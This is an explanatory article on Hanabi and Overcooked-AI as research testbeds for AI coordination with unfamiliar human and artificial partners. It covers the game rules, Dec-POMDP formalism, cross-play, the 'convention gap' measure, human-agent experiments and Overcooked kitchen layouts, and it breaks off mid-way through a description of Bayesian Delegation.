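# Hanabi and Overcooked as tests of how well AI plays with human partners

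## The two games and the terms used to study them

Hanabi is a card game and Overcooked is a video game. In both, all the players are on one team and share one score. Since 2019, AI researchers have used the two games to measure how well an artificial player cooperates with a partner it has never met, either a person or another program. This is a different skill from scoring well with copies of itself, because a stranger may have none of the habits that the player and its copies share.

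Researchers call an artificial player an agent. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has seen so far. A programmer can write a policy by hand, but most agents in this field learn theirs through reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays a very large number of games and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more points.

### Hanabi

The French designer Antoine Bauza published Hanabi in 2010, and in 2013 it won the Spiel des Jahres, an award for the year's best board game. Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour (red, green, blue, yellow and white), each in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards, ten of each colour: three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards in a two- or three-player game and four cards in a larger one. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see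 every hand except their own.

On a turn a player does one of these things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it. This costs one of the eight information tokens with which the team starts.
- Discard a card. The team gets a token back, and the player draws a replacement. Nobody may discard while the team still has all eight tokens.
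- Play a card. If it is the next card for its colour, it goes on the stack. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives. Either way the player draws again, and a 5 that completes a stack also earns back a token.

The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when every player has taken one last turn after someone draws the final card. Each card on the stacks is worth a point, so the maximum is 25, though some shuffles make 25 impossible (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*). A team that loses all three lives scores zero, but according to *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), much of the early research counted the cards played before the failure instead. Averages from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

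A two-player Hanabi team that completes all five stacks can give at most 29 hints. It starts with eight hint tokens, gains four from completed stacks (the fifth ends the game), and can gain up to 17 from discards. The limit on discards is 17 because 25 of the 50 cards are never played, and at least eight of those stay in hand: the players hold ten cards when the deck runs out and can play at most two of them. Identifying the 25 cards the team plays one by one would take 50 hints, since each hint gives either a colour or a rank. A hint can cover several cards at once, but that doesn't save enough hints to identify everything, so good players also infer information from a teammate's choice of hint.

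Bard and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google Brain, proposed Hanabi as a test because earlier successes in game-playing AI had not addressed the problem of playing with a partner. In chess, Go and two-player poker, one side's gain is the other's loss. A program can look for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only their own policy. Playing its part of any equilibrium guarantees the program at least a certain result against any opponent. Hanabi offers no such guarantee, because the same policy can be excellent with one teammate and useless with another.

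They also wanted a game that would reward theory of mind, which is explaining and predicting another player's actions from that player's beliefs and intentions. Their example is a driver who sees stopped cars ahead and infers that someone is on a crossing the driver cannot see. Beginners at Hanabi seem to reason similarly in their first game, pointing out playable cards because they realise that the holder cannot see them. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), which tests language models on the game, presents it as a more dynamic test of theory of mind than the static tasks psychologists use. But a high score alone does not prove that a player reasons this way, because two programs with a code agreed in advance could decode each other's hints.

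### Overcooked-AI

Overcooked is a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together and race to serve dishes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) presented Overcooked-AI, a simplified research version that the researchers had built at the University of California, Berkeley. Two cooks move around a small grid of floor tiles, counters, pots and dispensers. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup delivered gives the team 20 points. An episode usually lasts 400 timesteps.

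At every timestep, each cook picks one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact". Depending on the tile in front of the cook, "interact" can pick up an onion, drop it in a pot or hand over a finished soup. One soup takes nine interactions (two for each onion, then three for the dish) plus the walking in between, and the rules don't specify which cook does which. The dispensers never run out. The floor plan, or layout, varies, and it determines how much the cooks get in each other's way and how much each depends on the other. Later releases of the software allow more varied recipes. The *Overcooked-AI* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes soups of up to three ingredients.

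Carroll and colleagues built their Overcooked environment because they could find no existing one designed to make coordination hard. They argue that expecting too much of a partner lowers both players' scores, while expecting too much of an opponent does no harm, and they illustrate this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, a program assumes a perfect opponent and plans for 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the program assumes a perfect partner and aims for the 8 points the two could get together, but the partner blunders and they get 1, the lowest possible score.

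### One mathematical description for both

Researchers describe both games as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each player decides alone, "partially observable" that a player may see only part of the situation, and "Markov" that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the players' actions. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines a Dec-POMDP as a list of nine items, (N, S, {Aᵢ}, P, {Oᵢ}, Ω, μ₀, R, γ), whose contents are quite different in the two games.

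| Item | Meaning | Hanabi | Standard Overcooked-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | number of players | two to five | two |
| S | possible states of the game | all hands, the order of the deck, stacks, discards, tokens, lives | where the cooks stand, what they carry, what is in the pots and on the counters |
| Aᵢ | actions open to player i | hint, discard or play, one player at a time | six actions, both cooks at once |
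| P | how actions change the state | fixed by the rules once the deck is in order | fixed by the rules |
| Oᵢ, Ω | what player i can observe, and how that depends on the state | everything except the deck and the player's own hand | the whole kitchen |
| μ₀ | how the game starts | a random shuffle | the same way each time on a given layout |
| R | reward, the same for everyone | one point per card played | 20 points per soup |
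| γ | discount, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less | the researcher's choice | the researcher's choice |

Player i's history hᵢ is the sequence of everything that player has observed and done so far. A policy πᵢ(a | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action a after that history. For two players, the expected score of a team is

J(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

the average, over many games, of the discounted rewards at each timestep t, where sₜ is the state and aₜ the pair of actions. The important thing about J is that it takes both policies. No number in this framework measures how good π₁ is on its own.

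Separate viewpoints make the problem much harder to solve exactly. When a single agent sees everything, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove that no polynomial-time method exists for two or more agents with different partial views. This result concerns the worst case, and a particular game may be easier. They also distinguish these problems from an older model in which all the agents have the same information. Carroll and colleagues use this older model for their kitchen. It has no Oᵢ and no Ω because the agents' information does not differ.

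### Hidden cards and hidden intentions

In Hanabi, each player lacks different information about the cards, and usually only a teammate can supply it. In standard Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, and only the partner's intentions, habits and skill are hidden. For example, a player may not know whether the partner is going for a plate or another onion, whether they always walk clockwise around the counter, or how quickly they will notice that the soup is done. These are part of the partner's policy, not the state S, and the description of the game does not specify that policy.

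Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) explain in *OvercookedV2* that when players can see the whole kitchen, each can work out all the best joint plans from the current state alone and then carry out their half of one. Their plans fail only if they clash. When two cooks meet in a narrow passage, for example, either can step back, but coordination fails if both do or neither does. Because nothing in the standard game is random, two cooks who had agreed on a script beforehand could in principle follow it without looking at the kitchen, just by counting timesteps, but strangers have no such script.

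Hanabi players also face that uncertainty about their partner, along with uncertainty about their own hidden cards, and each makes the other worse. A player learns more about her cards from a hint if she knows when her teammate would give it, which depends on the teammate's policy. A convention is a shared rule for how to play that the game itself does not set. Examples are "a colour hint means that your newest card is playable" in Hanabi and "whoever is nearer the plates fetches them" in Overcooked.

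Players therefore use theory of mind differently in the two games. In Hanabi, a player has to keep track of what each teammate knows. Two cooks in the standard Overcooked kitchen see the same things, so each mainly has to work out what the other means to do next. Cooks don't all see the same things in OvercookedV2, a second version that Gessler and colleagues built with a limited field of view and recipes that not every cook can see.

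### Copies, strangers and the names of the tests

Suppose a researcher runs the same training program twice, from different random starting points, and so gets two pairs of players, (A₁, A₂) and (B₁, B₂). Self-play is training or testing in which the same policy, or policies that trained together, fill every seat. The self-play score of the first pair is J(A₁, A₂). Cross-play puts separately trained agents on one team:

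XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ].

With ten runs instead of two, the scores fill a ten-by-ten grid, with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else. The self-play–cross-play gap is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the rest. A wide gap often means that each pair has settled on its own conventions, although Gessler and colleagues warn that it can also result from unstable training or from agents that play badly in unfamiliar situations.

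A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner. If the partner's policy π₂ is fixed, the best response is the π₁ that maximizes J(π₁, π₂). If the partner could be any of several players, it is the π₁ with the highest average J over those players, weighted by how likely each is to be the partner.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner from the first game. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines the term more strictly. Several designers must build AI agents that will play together in games not known beforehand. The designers are allowed to agree on a learning method but not on the strategies it produces. Each agent's partner has therefore been trained independently with the same method. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021)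 explains that independent training represents the way people think a problem through separately, while the common method represents their similar approach to it.

Ideally, several teams would each write their own version of the method, but researchers nearly always run one program with different random seeds, the numbers that set its random choices. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut inflates scores, but only for one method, Other-Play, and one game, Yokai, a newer alternative to Hanabi. They varied the method's technical details and kept 11 versions that played competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference.

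Ad hoc teamwork is a broader term for joining unfamiliar teammates of any kind, including people, without agreeing on a plan beforehand. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed it as a challenge to the field, comparing it to passers-by who help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or first-aid training. The paper proposed taking a team that can do the task, replacing a random member with the new agent, and recording the score. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind such work: the agent and its teammates have had no chance to coordinate in advance, the agent cannot change how its teammates behave or learn, and all of them share a common goal. The agent may still observe its teammates beforehand, as in the test that Bard and colleagues recommend for Hanabi, where it first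 watches ten games that its future teammates play among themselves.

Mirsky and colleagues count zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, but the two can call for opposite behaviour. In a toy example from Hu and colleagues, two players each pull one of ten levers without conferring, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine, and which one depends on chance during training. Treutlein and colleagues observe that the best response to a population of such agents is also to pull one of those nine, for an average of about 0.11 points. In zero-shot coordination, where the partner is also preparing for a stranger, both should pull the tenth lever and score 0.9.

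### Where a human partner fits

A person playing with an agent meets all three ad hoc assumptions: the two have agreed on nothing in advance, the agent's designer cannot retrain the person, and both want to score well. The strict definition of zero-shot coordination fits poorly because the person was not trained with the agent's learning method. People bring conventions from games with other people, differ in skill, and may change how they play after a few rounds. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore class coordination with humans as a specialised form of ad hoc teamwork. Much of the literature uses "zero-shot coordination" more loosely, and even Hu and colleagues give humans as an example of novel partners.

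Strict zero-shot tests are still common in work that aims at human partners, largely because they need only computing time. Gessler and colleagues defend them as a filter, because a method is unlikely to produce agents that cooperate with people if its agents from separate training runs cannot cooperate with each other. Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. Treutlein and colleagues prove that, under a formal version of the original problem, an optimal method can have an arbitrary tie-breaking rule built into it. Every agent trained that way would follow the rule, but a person would have no way to guess it.

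## Reading a partner's hints in Hanabi

A two-player team can give at most 29 hints, which is too few to identify every card it plays, and larger teams can give fewer. Five players hold 20 cards when the deck runs out and can play at most five of them in the last round, so at least 15 stay in hand. The team can therefore discard at most ten of the 25 cards it never plays, which limits it to 22 hints.

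A hint's literal content also often doesn't settle whether a card can be played right now, which is what the player most needs to know. At the start of a game, only 1s can be played. They make up 15 of the 50 cards, so a card that its holder knows nothing about has a 30% chance of being playable, leaving aside the cards she can see in other hands. Suppose her partner tells her that it is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so the chance is still 30%, and the hint, taken literally, gives her no reason to play the card. Yet Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners confidently play such partly identified cards in their first game, because they take the hint itself as a sign that the card is playable.

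### What a hint implies

Bard and colleagues work through a position from a four-player game. It is Ann's turn, Ben plays next, and Ann knows nothing about her own cards. She can see that Ben holds a red 1, which is playable, and a yellow 1, which is not, because the yellow stack already has a 1. If she points out his 1s, he cannot tell which one to play, but if she says "red", she points to the red 1 alone.

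Ben learns only the card's colour from the hint itself, but he can infer more from Ann's choice to spend a token on it. Ann could have told Cara about her playable blue 1 instead, so Ann had little reason to mention Ben's red card unless he can play it. Ben might also guess that she named the colour rather than the rank because another of his cards is a 1 that he should not play.

Experienced players use the same reasoning for a move called the finesse. In the same position, with the white stack at 1 and the red stack empty, Cara holds a red 2, which nobody can play yet. Ann tells Cara that she has a 2. Cara reasons as Ben did, concludes that it must be the white 2 because no other 2 would fit, and gets ready to play it. Ben can see that the card is red and that Cara is about to make a mistake. Ann's hint makes sense only if she expects him to prevent the mistake by playing a red 1 from his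 own hand. So he plays a card that nobody has told him anything about, and the red stack moves to 1. Cara can then play her 2, so Ann has used one token to get two cards played.

Ben can infer from Ann's intentions that he has the red 1, but not which of his cards it is. For that, the players need a convention, such as that a finesse always refers to the newest card.

The two moves differ in how many beliefs about beliefs they involve:

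| Move | Player | What the player works out | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single red card | Ben | Ann knows that my card is playable | first |
| Single red card | Ann | Ben will conclude that I know his card is playable | second |
| Finesse | Ben | Ann expects Cara to believe that her 2 is playable | second |
| Finesse | Ann | Ben will realise that I expect Cara to believe that her 2 is playable | third |

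This is the shortest way to count the levels. Cara believes her 2 is playable because she thinks Ann wants her to play it, and including that reason adds another level. Published labels match the shortest count. Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, class playing a hinted card as first-order theory of mind and a finesse as second-order, although in their variant the player who gets the hint has to wait. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), a test of language models, prompts the receiver of a hint for a first-order account of why the teammate gave it, and the giver for a second-order account of how the receiver will take it. A person who has memorised the finesse as a rule may not go through any of these steps during a game.

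The finesse works because Ann and Ben share knowledge that Cara lacks. With more players, each subgroup can have its own shared knowledge, which is hard to express formally. *A Logical Analysis of Hanabi* (2025) describes a five-player deal in which one player holds two of the 5s and another holds the other three. The remaining three players can see every 5, and each knows that the other two can as well, while the two holders know much less. The paper's logic can express common knowledge only for all the players together.

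Good players also hint to stop a teammate from discarding the last copy of a card. If Ann sometimes says "red" for that reason, Ben can be less sure that "red" means "play this", even when it does. Players can also learn from the lack of a hint. If a group points out playable cards as soon as it can, a card that nobody mentions is probably not playable yet.

Players who agree on a code in advance can get much more out of each hint. For the five-player game, Christopher Cox and colleagues adapted a trick from puzzles in which people must guess the colour of their own hats. Each hand gets a number from 0 to 7 that stands for a recommended action (play one of the four cards, or discard one of them). The hint-giver adds up the numbers of the four hands she can see and divides by 8. She signals the remainder by choosing among eight kinds of hint (colour or rank, to any one of four teammates).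 If the four numbers are 3, 6, 1 and 5, they add up to 15, so the remainder is 7. The player whose number is 5 sees the other three hands, which add up to 10 and leave a remainder of 2, and she subtracts 2 from 7 to get her own number. The other three players do the same calculation, so all four learn their recommended actions from one hint. Bard and colleagues tested a program called WTFWThat, which uses a related code, and five copies of it averaged 24.89 points out of 25. A stranger who does not know the code would learn only the literal content of these hints, and would probably misread them.

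People at a table also pick up cues that are not moves in the game. Bard and colleagues mention eye movements and how long a partner takes to decide. A long hesitation before a discard may suggest that the player looked for a good hint and could not find one. *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players* (2020) describes agents that use the timing of a person's actions as extra information.

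### Why nobody computes the perfect conventions

In principle, a team could calculate the best possible set of conventions before the game. Bernstein and colleagues proved that such problems are NEXP-hard, even with only two players, so no polynomial-time method can solve all of them. NEXP-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in exponential time, where the answer may be exponentially long.

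The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a cooperative game. Two players each learn the position of one square on a board, and each must name a tile for that square without knowing the other's square. If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must match. To succeed every time, the players must agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole board, and the board can be exponentially larger than the description of the puzzle. Hanabi conventions are similar because what a player should do with one hand depends on what the team has agreed to do with all the others.

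A single player with a partial view has an easier problem. She can summarize everything she has seen as a belief state, which gives a probability for each possible state of the game, and plan from that. Her problem belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the players' lack of a shared belief state. If they could announce everything they saw, they could plan as one player, but Hanabi's limit on hints prevents this.

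These results do not prove that Hanabi itself is intractable, because a real deck has only 50 cards. Hidden information is also only part of the difficulty. Bard and colleagues cite a proof that a generalised Hanabi with larger decks is NP-hard even for one player who controls every seat and knows the order of the deck. (NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time.) In practice, people and programs rely on rules of thumb and learned conventions.

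### The literal chance that a play will fail

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measure how much real players read into each other's hints by comparing actual results with those that the literal information predicts. For every card someone played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards that the player could see.

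In their worked example, a player knows from hints that one of her cards is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3. She can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in her partner's hand or the discard pile. She drew her other cards after those hints, so she knows nothing about them.

| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies she can see | Copies left | Playable now? |
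|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 (on the stack) | 1 | no |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 (one on the stack) | 0 | no |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

Of the eight copies left, only the red 2 and the two blue 4s are playable. If the hint is taken literally, the chance of failure is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%.

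The calculation gets longer when the player also knows something about her other cards. If hints have identified another card in her hand as the last unseen red 2, for example, the card in question cannot be a red 2. To allow for this, Fukushima and colleagues consider every assignment x of identities to the whole hand that agrees with the hints. They weight each one by the number of ways the unseen cards could produce it:

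W(x) = ∏ᵥ mᵥ(mᵥ − 1)…(mᵥ − nᵥ + 1).

Here mᵥ is the number of unseen copies of card v, nᵥ is the number of times v appears in the assignment, and a card that does not appear contributes a factor of 1. The literal failure probability p̂ is the share of the total weight on assignments in which the played card does not fit.

### The convention gap

The convention gap is the average predicted failure minus the observed failure rate. For N plays, with yᵢ equal to 1 if play i failed and 0 if it succeeded,

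gap = (1/N) Σᵢ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ.

If plays like the one in the example failed only 10% of the time, the gap would be 62.5 − 10 = +52.5 percentage points. A negative gap means plays failed more often than the literal information predicted.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that, over a large number of games, the gap approaches zero under three conditions:

1. Every order of the deck is equally likely.
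2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their visible results, such as which cards a hint points to.
3. The player whose plays count knows nothing about the hidden cards beyond the record of the game. She has not seen the deck before, and she gets no clues from chat or hesitation.

This follows from Bayes' rule. Given the record of a game up to a play, the probability of any deck order is proportional to the product of three factors: how likely that order was from the start, how likely the partner was to make the recorded choices with that deck, and how likely the player was to make hers. Under the three conditions, each factor is the same for every deck order that fits the record, so all of those orders remain equally likely. The literal calculation assumes this, so it gives the true probability of failure for every play, and the differences average out to zero.

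Ordinary play breaks only the condition on the partner. A partner who picks one of the five card positions at random and names that card's colour or rank would satisfy it, but one who prefers to hint at playable cards does not, because she is more likely to say "red" about a red 1 than about a red 4. If the deck is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap shows that the partner's choice of hints conveyed more than their literal content. It does not prove that the player understood the extra meaning, because a player who simply plays whatever card the partner points to can also produce a large gap if the partner tends to point to playable cards.

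Fukushima and colleagues checked the theorem with simulated partners that satisfied all three conditions. The gap was −0.01 points over about 2.06 million plays. When they paired two of the same simulated players with partners that hinted at playable cards, the gap rose to between +1.15 and +15.50 points.

### People with people, and programs with programs

The researchers applied the measure to two-player games from three sources. For human pairs, they took recent games from hanab.live, a public website for playing Hanabi, and removed plays by known or suspected bots. For people with AI partners, they used a public collection from an earlier experiment. For AI pairs, they simulated games with seven rule-based agents, which follow fixed lists of instructions such as "play a card that is certain to fit; otherwise point out a playable card".

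| | Human pairs | People with AI partners | Rule-based AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 425 | 2,035 | 4,900 |
| Plays | 9,017 | 15,472 (by people) | 62,479 |
| Predicted failure | 31.4% | 39.1% | 8.0% |
| Observed failure | 5.3% | 22.7% | 8.6% |
| Convention gap (points) | +26.2 | +16.4 | −0.6 |
| Plays certain to succeed | 42.1% | 35.1% | 81.7% |

In human pairs, most of the gap between expected and actual failures comes from cards that exactly one hint had pointed to, which made up 65% of plays. Based on the literal information alone, 41.1% of these plays should have failed, but 5.5% did. Another 5% of plays used cards that no hint had pointed to. Of these, 68.5% should have failed, but 22.3% did. The finesse described above needs a third player, so it cannot explain these plays, but two-player teams have other conventions about unhinted cards.

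Comparing the cards in each hand gives stronger evidence that the players were using the extra information. If they had always played the card with the lowest literal risk on those turns, 15.6% of the plays would have failed. The cards they chose had a higher literal risk, yet only 5.3% failed. Always playing the card their partner had pointed to last would have failed on 26.7% of the turns, so they were not simply following that rule.

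The gap of +26.2 points is probably high for human players in general. The hanab.live community publishes a detailed system of conventions, and Fukushima and colleagues expect its players to rely on conventions more than casual players do. It is also impossible to tell from the logs whether the players chatted or picked up on each other's pauses, which would break the condition about outside information. The sample leaves out unfinished games, which could matter because Bard and colleagues had noticed that online players often quit once a perfect score is out of reach. Leaving those games out made little difference, because their gap was only slightly larger, at +28.5 points.

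The figure for AI pairs is much less informative than it seems. Four of the seven agents played only cards that were certain to fit, so their predicted and observed failure rates were both zero, and the gap had to be zero however informative their partners' hints were. Two others play a card if it is at least 60% likely to fit, and the gap on their uncertain plays was close to zero. The last agent, called Flawed, does so at 25%, and its plays failed more often than predicted. All seven are hand-written programs, and trained agents can behave quite differently. For agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, a method that controls how much they read into past actions, the gap ranged from +1.6 to +21.7 points.

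### Three agents and their human partners

The games between people and AI come from an experiment by Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (2017). They started from Hirotaka Osawa's existing agent, Outer State, and built two new ones, Intentional and Full. All three play a card when the information they have shows that it fits, and only Full also plays cards without that certainty. The agents differ mainly in how they give and interpret hints.

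Outer first looks for a playable card in the partner's hand and names its colour or rank, whichever it has not named before. If there is no such card, it gives a hint about some other card to add to what the partner knows. This is sensible with a partner that collects facts and waits until it is certain, but it can backfire with a person. Eger and colleagues give the example of a player who holds four red cards, none of them playable. Naming red tells her a lot about her hand, but she is likely to conclude that one of the four is playable.

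The two new agents are based on the philosopher H. P. Grice's argument that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant and unambiguous. The Intentional agent first labels each card in its partner's hand with what should happen to it: play, discard, possibly discard, or keep. It then predicts the response to each hint it could give, assuming that the partner will play a card the hint points to if it might be playable, discard it if it cannot be playable but might be expendable, and otherwise keep it. It rejects any hint that would lead the partner to play the wrong card or discard a card the team needs. It scores the remaining hints, with 3 points for each correct play, 2 for discarding a useless card and 1 for discarding a spare copy, and gives the hint with the highest total.

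Full chooses its hints in the same way and also uses the rule to interpret the hints it receives. When a person hints at a card that might be playable, Full assumes the person wants that card played and plays it.

In simulated games, two copies of Outer averaged 12.8 points and two copies of Intentional averaged 12.6. Intentional's hints did not improve the score because an Intentional partner waits for certainty instead of acting on what the hints imply. Two copies of Full, which does act on what hints imply, averaged 17.1. Full paired with Outer averaged only 6.9 because Full treated Outer's filler hints as instructions.

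With human partners, Intentional's hints did help. Eger and colleagues recruited 224 people, mostly through board-game websites, and gave each a randomly chosen agent for the first game. Those who got Intentional scored significantly higher than those who got Outer or Full. Many people played more games, each with a randomly chosen agent. Over all 1,211 games, Intentional and Full both did significantly better than Outer, but the difference between Intentional and Full was no longer significant. Scores with Outer got slightly worse as people played more. Eger and colleagues suggest that players had come to expect purposeful hints, which Outer did not always give.

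Fukushima and colleagues used a later, larger release of these games to look at the individual plays:

| Partner | Full | Intentional | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure of the cards people played | 38.5% | 37.9% | 40.6% |
| Observed failure | 14.4% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Convention gap (points) | +24.1 | +20.2 | +6.2 |
| Cards pointed to by the agent's hints that were playable | 57.4% | 59.3% | 43.5% |
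| Failures when the person played a card straight after a hint | 7.6% | 8.3% | 30.8% |

Judged by the literal information alone, people's plays were about equally risky with all three agents, but they failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The last two rows suggest that this was because people tended to treat a hint as an invitation to play, and more than half of the cards Outer's hints pointed to were not playable. Outer's hints gave slightly more literal information about the person's whole hand, ruling out 39% of the remaining possibilities on average, compared with about 36% for the other two agents, but they revealed less about the particular cards they pointed to.

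People also sometimes saw signals that were not there. When they played a card that none of the AI's hints had pointed to, the play failed 84.3% of the time, more often than the 72.2% predicted from the literal information. In human pairs, such plays had succeeded far more often than predicted.

Two of the 228 participants in the larger data set made 53% of the human plays, which might have skewed these results. But when Fukushima and colleagues gave every participant equal weight, the gap was still more than 14 points larger with Full and with Intentional than with Outer. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer also had a larger gap with Full.

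A larger gap does not mean better play. Full acted on what people's hints implied, which gave its own plays a gap of +16.9 points, but 15.4% of those plays failed. Outer and Intentional, which waited for certainty, had a gap of zero and almost never failed. The human players' gap was largest with Full, but they had their highest average score, 12.1, with Intentional under the official rules, which give zero points for a game with three failed plays.

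## Acting at the same time as a partner in Overcooked

Hanabi players take turns, and the rules don't limit how long a player can think about a hint. In Overcooked, both cooks act at every timestep, so each has to choose a move before seeing the other's move for that timestep. The game continues even if the cooks haven't worked out who will fetch the plate.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, distinguish three demands on cooks who share a kitchen. They should divide the work when two jobs can go on in parallel. They should work on the same job when neither can do it alone, for example if only one can reach the tomatoes and only the other can reach the knife, or when sharing is faster. And they should stay out of each other's way. Mistakes in any of these waste time. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) gives the example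 of two players who each fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains that, under the game's rules, neither player moves if both step towards the same tile.

To avoid these mistakes, a cook has to predict the partner's next subtask, such as putting an onion in the pot, while the partner is still on the way to it. If she waits until she sees the partner pick up a plate, she may already have walked halfway to the plates herself.

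### The five standard layouts

Carroll and colleagues tested their agents in five kitchen layouts, most of which they designed to make either movement or strategy difficult. The scores below come from ten agents that Gessler and colleagues trained separately in self-play for each layout.

| Layout | Floor plan | Main demand | Can one cook make soup alone? | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
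| Cramped Room | one small shared room | avoiding collisions | yes | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | two separate areas, each with everything a cook needs | doing the jobs that suit one's own side | yes | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | a single loop of free tiles | agreeing on a direction | yes | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | onions and dishes on one side of a counter, pots and serving area on the other | handing over what the partner needs | no | 199 | 138 |
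| Counter Circuit | a loop around a long counter | passing onions across instead of carrying them round | yes | 163 | 59 |

In Cramped Room, either cook can do every step, and the difficulty is mostly that the cooks get in each other's way. Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep trying to take one route to the serving area even when a person was blocking it and another route was open, and people learned to stay out of the agents' way.

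In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the cooks can't collide because each has a separate area. Each can make soup without help, as *ZSC-Eval* (2023) points out, but one side is better for filling pots and the other for delivering soup. A cook therefore needs to know what the partner is leaving undone. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents used only the top pot, so when a person filled the bottom one, the agent waited for a soup that nobody was making.

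In Coordination Ring, the cooks must travel between opposite corners, and they block each other if they go round in opposite directions. Self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go in a particular direction during each part of the job. People had no preferred direction, so the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way.

Forced Coordination also removes collisions, but neither cook can serve a soup alone. The cook with the supplies has to judge whether the partner needs another onion or a dish. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) explains why this layout is hard to learn. The supplier earns nothing until the other cook knows how to use the supplies, and the other cook can't learn that until supplies arrive. They rarely arrive while both cooks act at random.

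Counter Circuit has the same traffic problem as Coordination Ring, plus a shortcut that is easy to miss. One cook can put onions on the middle counter, and the other can pick them up on the far side, next to the pots. This saves a long walk, but only if the partner picks up the onions.

### A person who goes for a plate

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem of prediction with a moment from Asymmetric Advantages. A soup is ready, and a second pot still needs onions. The person is near the dish dispenser and the finished soup, while the AI is facing the unfilled pot. Because of the kitchen's layout, the best plan is for the person to turn round and fetch an onion while the AI gets a dish and delivers the soup. But the person seems to be going for a dish.

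An AI that expects its partner to play perfectly will assume that the person is about to turn round and fetch the onion, so it carries on towards its own dish dispenser. Both cooks end up fetching a dish for the same soup, and nobody fills the second pot. If the AI had correctly predicted what the person would do, it could have fetched the onion itself. That would have been slower than the ideal division of labour but much better than both cooks fetching dishes.

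Replanning after each of the partner's moves does not necessarily solve this. One of Carroll and colleagues' agents calculates the best plan for both cooks, takes the first step, and makes a new plan after seeing the partner's move. Each new plan still assumes that the partner will play her part perfectly from then on. If she takes another step towards the plates, the agent may calculate a plan in which she turns round one step later.

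### Bayesian Delegation

Wang and colleagues designed Bayesian Delegation, a method for inferring a partner's subtask from her movements. They tested it in their own version of Overcooked, where cooks chop vegetables, put them on a plate and deliver the dish in as few timesteps as possible, up to a limit of 100.

The agent considers every possible allocation d of cooks to subtasks. With two cooks and two subtasks there are four: two in which the cooks do different things and two in which they work on the same thing. It gives each allocation a starting probability, the prior:

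P(d) ∝ Σ 1/V_T(s), summed over the subtasks T in d.

V_T(s) is roughly the estimated number of timesteps needed to finish subtask T from the current state s. Allocations with quicker subtasks are therefore more likely. An allocation has zero probability if it includes a subtask that nobody can start yet, such as plating a tomato that has not been chopped.

The agent then watches what the cooks do. For each allocation, it works out how likely their moves would be if they were following it:

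P(aₜ | sₜ, d) ∝ ∏ᵢ exp(β Q_Tᵢ(sₜ, aᵢ)).

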